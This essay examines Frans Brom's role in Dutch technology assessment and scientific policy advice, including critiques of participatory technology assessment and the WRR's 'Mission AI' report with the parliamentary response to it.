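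The institute's later report "Urgent Upgrade" (2017) is even less closely connected to Brom. It responded to a Senate motion of September 2014, which asked for research into whether the country needed a committee on the ethics of digitalisation. Brom was still at the institute then, but the report appeared about two years after he left. Its examples include bots that manipulate elections and software that helps judges estimate whether an offender will reoffend but turns out to discriminate.

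### Does technology assessment hide its own values?

Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) make a criticism in *Making the invisible visible* that applies to much of this work. They argue that technology assessment presents itself as neutral, although nobody can assess a technology without some idea of what is good or bad for society.

They find such ideas at two levels. The first is the belief behind the whole activity, that decisions improve when more kinds of people take part. The second is within each project, where the organisers choose the participants and frame the questions. Organisers often ask citizens about values but do not invite them to criticise how experts selected the facts. Technology developers may dismiss hard-to-measure worries, such as whether food is "natural", as "soft" impacts. Discussions tend to be about whether people will accept a technology, although the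 ethical question is whether it is acceptable.

Lucivero and colleagues want practitioners to show how participants negotiate the terms of a discussion, to open its rules and built-in biases to debate, and to examine their own ideal of good decision-making. They do not ask practitioners to get rid of their values.

Brom's account does well on the last point. He and van Est called technology assessment a democratic practice in the title of their article, and the shale gas paper states which theory of democracy it uses. Brom also did not ignore soft concerns, since his thesis had addressed the concern that biotechnology is "unnatural".

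He deals less well with the values inside a project. The shale gas paper explained why it went beyond the ministry's question, but it also called for political clarity about the role of gas in the energy transition before anyone drilled a test well. That puts the burden of proof on the supporters of drilling. Someone who cared most about energy independence or state revenue might have wanted to drill first, to find out how much gas there was. The paper took the climate goal from government policy, which is reasonable for an institute that serves parliament, but it did not discuss this as a choice about which value comes first.

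Other critics have focused on consensus. *Participation Beyond Consensus* (Van Bouwel and Van Oudheusden, 2017) argues from its authors' own experience that participatory technology assessment makes disagreement seem illegitimate by appealing so strongly to agreement. A later handbook chapter, Delvenne and Parotte's *Technology assessment and democratic theories*, cites van Est and Brom for the view that deliberative theories, which favour reasoned discussion, are at the core of the field. It adds that the field has neglected theories that value conflict. The shale gas report is an exception because it drew on Mouffe in 2013, five years before Delvenne and Parotte recommended her to the field.

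The two differ from Brom's group on how far to apply her ideas. In their 2018 article they want institutes to give up the "myth of neutrality", declare their political identity and distinguish supporters from adversaries. They point out that a reputation for balance did not save the American office, which a Republican majority closed in 1995. But their other main example, the Flemish parliament's institute, suggests that openly choosing allies would also put an institute at risk. Some politicians associated the Flemish institute with the socialists and greens who had backed it, and it lost its protection when those parties lost influence.

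Brom's co-author has since taken up the question. *Thinking parliamentary technology assessment politically* (van Est, 2019) describes democratic policymaking as a mixture of power, scientific inquiry, participation and deliberation, each with its own ideal, such as truth or political equality. An institute can state and defend these ideals without siding with a party. The shale gas report partly did this, because it recommended how the country should decide but took no position on whether it should drill. Its conditions would still have delayed drilling, so a company waiting for a permit would be unlikely to have considered the report neutral.

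## What part has Brom had in the WRR's advice on digital technology and AI?

Brom was secretary of the WRR when it published *Mission AI*, its main report on artificial intelligence, in November 2021. Haroon Sheikh, Corien Prins and Erik Schrijvers wrote the report, and Brom co-edits the series in which the English edition appeared. His own recent work is about how scholars should advise governments, and there is no known article, speech or interview in which he sets out his views on AI.

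### The chair in scientific policy advice

In May 2017, Brom took up a chair in Utrecht in the "normativity" of scientific policy advice, meaning the values and standards involved in giving it. According to Utrecht University, he studies how the ways of reasoning in science, policy and politics interact, how pluralist democracies organise scientific advice, and the adviser's professional role.

These are practical questions for someone in his post, because a finding that a scientist considers too uncertain to publish may be enough for a minister who has to decide next week.

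Brom does not appear to have published an inaugural lecture, so his views have to be drawn from a talk and his later writing. The WRR's *Colloquium on evidence-based policy making* (2019) summarises the talk, which he gave in Petten in December 2019 at a colloquium of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Brom described a series of translations, in which a social issue becomes a policy question, the policy question becomes a scientific one, and the findings become evidence for policy. Meaning can get lost at every step. Suppose a ministry asks whether a benefits system treats people fairly, and researchers answer by comparing error rates between groups. If the ministry then announces that the system is fair, it has answered a narrower question than the one people asked.

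In *Ethicists in Animal Welfare Policy*, Brom (2025) adapted Roger Pielke's scheme for scientists from *The Honest Broker* (2007) to describe four roles for ethicists. His example was ritual slaughter. A "pure philosopher" develops a theory of what people owe animals and stays out of the policy debate. An "ethics advocate" starts from one theory and argues for a position, such as a ban on slaughter without stunning. An "ethics facilitator" clarifies where the two sides disagree, perhaps over how much the animal suffers or how far religious freedom extends. An "engaged philosopher" reframes the dispute to identify more options, such as stunning the animal directly after the cut.

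Brom warned that in a polarised debate, others may use an ethicist's work for their own ends. For instance, someone hostile to a religious minority could use a careful argument about animal pain against that minority.

Brom (2026) argues in *Orienting Public Policy*, published in August, that ethicists should help people disagree more productively rather than aim for consensus or impose moral conclusions. He divides this work into explicating, engaging and orienting. The abstract of his chapter *A roadmap for ethics advice for public policy* defines explicating as uncovering the values, stakeholders and facts in a policy issue, along with what ethicists have already written about it. The book opens with a WRR report on climate justice, which the first chapter, *Ethics and public policy*, presents as an example of clarifying assumptions without prescribing an outcome.

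In the book, Brom also revises the idea of a public morality that was central to his thesis. In 1997 he wanted the state to help develop a shared morality about animals. Now he wants citizens to share a democratic morality, guided by equality, human dignity and the rule of law and open to reinterpretation. This is easier for a liberal to accept, because people can share it and still disagree about animals. But the engaged philosopher's role is harder to defend as neutral, because whoever reframes a debate decides which new options to bring in, and opponents may reasonably see that as taking sides.

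### AI as a system technology

The council usually picks its own subjects, but the government asked for the AI report. The state secretary for economic affairs made the request on 11 June 2018, according to the minister's covering letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2021). The WRR's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the government wanted a broad, multidisciplinary study to supplement the many studies it already had.

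*Mission AI*, by Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, draws on academic literature, policy documents and interviews with more than 170 outside experts. The people they consulted included Linda Kool and Rinie van Est of the Rathenau Instituut, where Van Est had been Brom's colleague.

They classify AI as a "system technology", like the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. Such a technology has uses in almost every part of society, so nobody can list its effects in advance. A single law or one-off programme will therefore not be enough, and the government has to keep working on how AI fits into society. They derived five recurring tasks from the history of the earlier technologies. The cabinet later listed their recommendations, two for each task, in an annex to its response.

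| Task | What it involves | Recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demystification | Correcting exaggerated fears and hopes | Make learning about AI an explicit aim of government; improve public understanding, starting with registers of algorithms |
| Contextualisation | Making AI work in practice | Choose a Dutch "AI identity" and adapt the technical environment in the chosen fields; train and certify people who work with AI |
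| Engagement | Involving civil society and citizens | Help civil society organisations deal with AI; organise feedback between developers, users and the people affected |
| Regulation | Setting rules that will last | Draw up a broad legislative agenda for the digital environment; use the law to steer surveillance, data collection and concentrations of power |
| Positioning | Deciding on the country's international position | Pursue "AI diplomacy", especially within the EU; strengthen defences against information warfare and the export of digital dictatorship |

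A final recommendation was to build a policy infrastructure for AI, beginning with a coordination centre under a committee of ministers. According to a set of slides with the report's Dutch title, *Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie*, the centre would collect expertise, monitor developments, support policy officials, draw politicians' attention to new issues and act as the official contact point under the EU's planned AI law. It could also publish an annual "State of AI in the Netherlands".

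The comparison with electricity is useful for thinking about institutions because it directs attention to training, standards and the distribution of power, which debates about the newest product tend to miss. It is less useful for predicting what AI systems will do. The report uses a European definition under which AI systems act with some degree of autonomy to reach specific goals, which an electric motor does not do.

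One prediction in the WRR's *AI at a Turning Point* also dated quickly. The opening chapter says that humans wrote the whole report and predicts that they will also write future advisory reports and most journalism. The English edition, adapted for foreign readers but not updated, came out on 31 January 2023. Six days earlier, a member of parliament had told a committee that ChatGPT wrote all of an opinion article that she and a colleague had published in that day's newspaper.

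### The cabinet's response and the debate in parliament

The cabinet that received the report left the reply to its successor, which sent it on 7 October 2022, almost eleven months after publication. Six ministers and state secretaries signed the reply, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2022). They agreed that AI is a system technology with a fundamental effect on the economy and society, but added that the effect is not only negative. They cited drones that inspect wind turbines and software that helps doctors diagnose certain cancers.

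The cabinet made several specific promises:

- It would make government organisations list their algorithms in a public register, including at least the high-risk ones.
- It would set up a supervisor for algorithms during 2023.
- It would combine the existing guidelines for government use of algorithms in a single framework.
- It would spend €2 million a year from 2022 to 2026 on people's digital skills, a modest sum for a country of more than seventeen million.

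On other points the cabinet mostly described work already under way. The WRR had asked it to choose the fields in which the Netherlands would develop and use AI. In the annex, the cabinet declined, saying it preferred knowledge that many sectors could use, though it named human-centred AI as a core value of the Dutch identity. On certifying people who work with AI, it pointed to the coming European law, existing research labs and training modules. In the covering letter, it did not mention the coordination centre and instead pointed to the existing AI action plan and the new state secretary for digitalisation.

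The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) records a committee debate on the response, held on 25 January 2023 with four members present, including the chair. Van Weerdenburg, of the right-wing PVV, called the response a big evasive manoeuvre and an insult to the WRR. She read out phrases from it, such as "it is on the agenda" and "Brussels deals with that", and said she had expected a plan with a timetable. Dekker-Abdulaziz, who was chairing, shared some of the frustration but pointed out that the cabinet had just launched the supervisor and the register. Van Weerdenburg conceded that this counted as doing something, but said nothing else did.

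The other two speakers were milder. Rajkowski, the member of the conservative-liberal VVD who had published the article by ChatGPT, agreed with the cabinet's general line but thought it might need to move faster. She also asked how it would carry out the "AI diplomacy". Bouchallikh, of GroenLinks (the Greens), welcomed the register but objected to an exception for algorithms used in law enforcement, where citizens' rights are most at risk. She also doubted whether the data protection authority, which was to supervise algorithms, had enough money and staff.

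Van Weerdenburg's complaint was fair for much of the annex, which often answers a recommendation with a list of existing projects. But the WRR had made this easy, because a government can almost always say that it is already "learning about AI", and that claim is harder to check than the existence of a register.

Two months later, members of parliament Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga (2023) returned to the coordination centre in *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga*. They reminded the house that the WRR had found existing policy inadequate and had proposed the centre as a first step. They described it as a place where policy departments, supervisors and executive agencies could meet regularly and learn from one another.

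### What became of the recommendations

The results are clearest in the supervision of algorithms. The data protection authority now reports regularly on the risks of AI in the Netherlands. The cabinet responded to the fourth report in August 2025, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The sixth, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), came out in February 2026 and describes a sharp rise in the use of AI in recruitment, with employers using it to write vacancies and run video interviews, and applicants using it to polish their letters.

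The register also exists now, though not solely because of the WRR. The cabinet cited a parliamentary document from the 2020–2021 session for its plan to make registration compulsory by law, and that session had ended before the WRR's report appeared.

Progress on other recommendations has been slower or harder to trace to the WRR:

- **AI diplomacy.** In a reply to another advisory report during the 2025–2026 session, which the Tweede Kamer published, the cabinet was still developing an international AI strategy. It hoped the strategy would make its efforts more coherent.
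- **A Dutch AI identity.** The government has kept to its broad approach. *Fiche 1*, a government paper from 2025 on European AI plans, describes an investment programme, seven regional AI hubs and working groups for different sectors.
- **Public control over the digital environment.** The coalition agreement of January 2026 calls on the government to take charge because the country has become too dependent on foreign technology. The WRR had asked for something similar. The Rathenau Instituut, however, explains the urgency by geopolitics and notes that the agreement follows, among other sources, the Draghi report on European competitiveness.
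- **The coordination centre.** There is no sign that the government set it up in the form the WRR proposed.

Officials adopted the report's vocabulary. The government's vision on generative AI, written after the launch of ChatGPT and published by the Tweede Kamer, opens by describing AI as a system technology that will affect every area of policy. A 2025 letter in the Tweede Kamer papers about a planned facility to give Dutch organisations more computing power and expertise begins its background section with the WRR's description of AI. *Fiche 1* still lists the cabinet's response to the WRR among the documents that set out its policy.

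Using the term does not mean that politicians act on it. In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, member of parliament Dassen complains that politicians treat AI as just another promising innovation and that concrete proposals to promote or regulate it are largely missing. The WRR had introduced the term to discourage that attitude.

### Other WRR work on digital subjects

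The AI report was one of several on digital technology. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een rondetafelgesprek* (2019) records that Schrijvers described the others to a temporary parliamentary committee on 23 September 2019. Two weeks earlier the WRR had published a report on digital disruption, in which it argued that prevention was not enough and that the government also needed a plan for when systems fail. In a report on big data, it recommended regulating how organisations analyse and use data, not only how they collect them. Schrijvers also mentioned a report on protecting the internet's basic protocols from interference by states. Another, from 2011, before Brom's time, was about how government agencies had linked their data systems without anyone being clearly responsible for errors that spread between them.

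At the same hearing, Schrijvers objected to the constant focus on the latest trend. He said he had worked on big data a few years earlier and hardly anyone talked about it now, although the underlying questions remained. Sheikh added that the WRR was already studying AI and had found many private uses in a legal grey area, some of which disadvantaged certain groups. The idea of a system technology, published two years later, was partly a way to look beyond such trends.

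Most of the WRR's more recent work has been on other subjects, but it has begun a study of retraining workers as technology changes the labour market. PulseAugur's *Dutch Council for Government Policy researches reskilling for AI-driven job market changes*, an automated news summary, describes the study as being about AI, but the WRR's announcement refers more generally to "technological innovation".

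### What the documents show of Brom's role

The preface to *Mission AI* credits its three authors and four people who supported them, including the council member Mark Bovens and the staff member Monique Steijns, and thanks six outside reviewers. Brom is not among them. He is listed at the front of the book, with Prins, as editor of the series Research for Policy. The series publishes WRR studies on all kinds of subjects, so this credit shows that he helped bring the WRR's work to foreign readers, but not that he had a particular role in the AI study.

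His other connection is that, as secretary, he ran the office where Sheikh and Schrijvers were senior research fellows. He may well have discussed drafts with them, but the published documents do not show it.

Others spoke for the WRR on these subjects. Sheikh and Schrijvers answered parliament's questions in 2019. Prins, as chair, explained the AI report to the press, for instance in *WRR geeft overheid en samenleving huiswerk over AI* on the cancer care website Oncologie.nu.

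Some of the ideas resemble those of Brom's former department. At the hearing, Sheikh said that people's contact with computers was becoming more intimate, moving from the mouse to the touchscreen, the voice and the eye. Van Est had made a similar argument at the Rathenau Instituut in 2014, when Brom was head of technology assessment. But Sheikh could have come across the idea in many ways, including through Van Est's publications.

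Brom seems to have come closest to the subject himself in the talks on social media, learning analytics and the "precoded web" that he gave before he joined the WRR. The cases in his 2026 book are about climate justice, animal experiments and food. The publisher's note on him lists his work on agriculture, animal ethics, food policy, genetic modification and parliamentary technology assessment, but does not mention AI.
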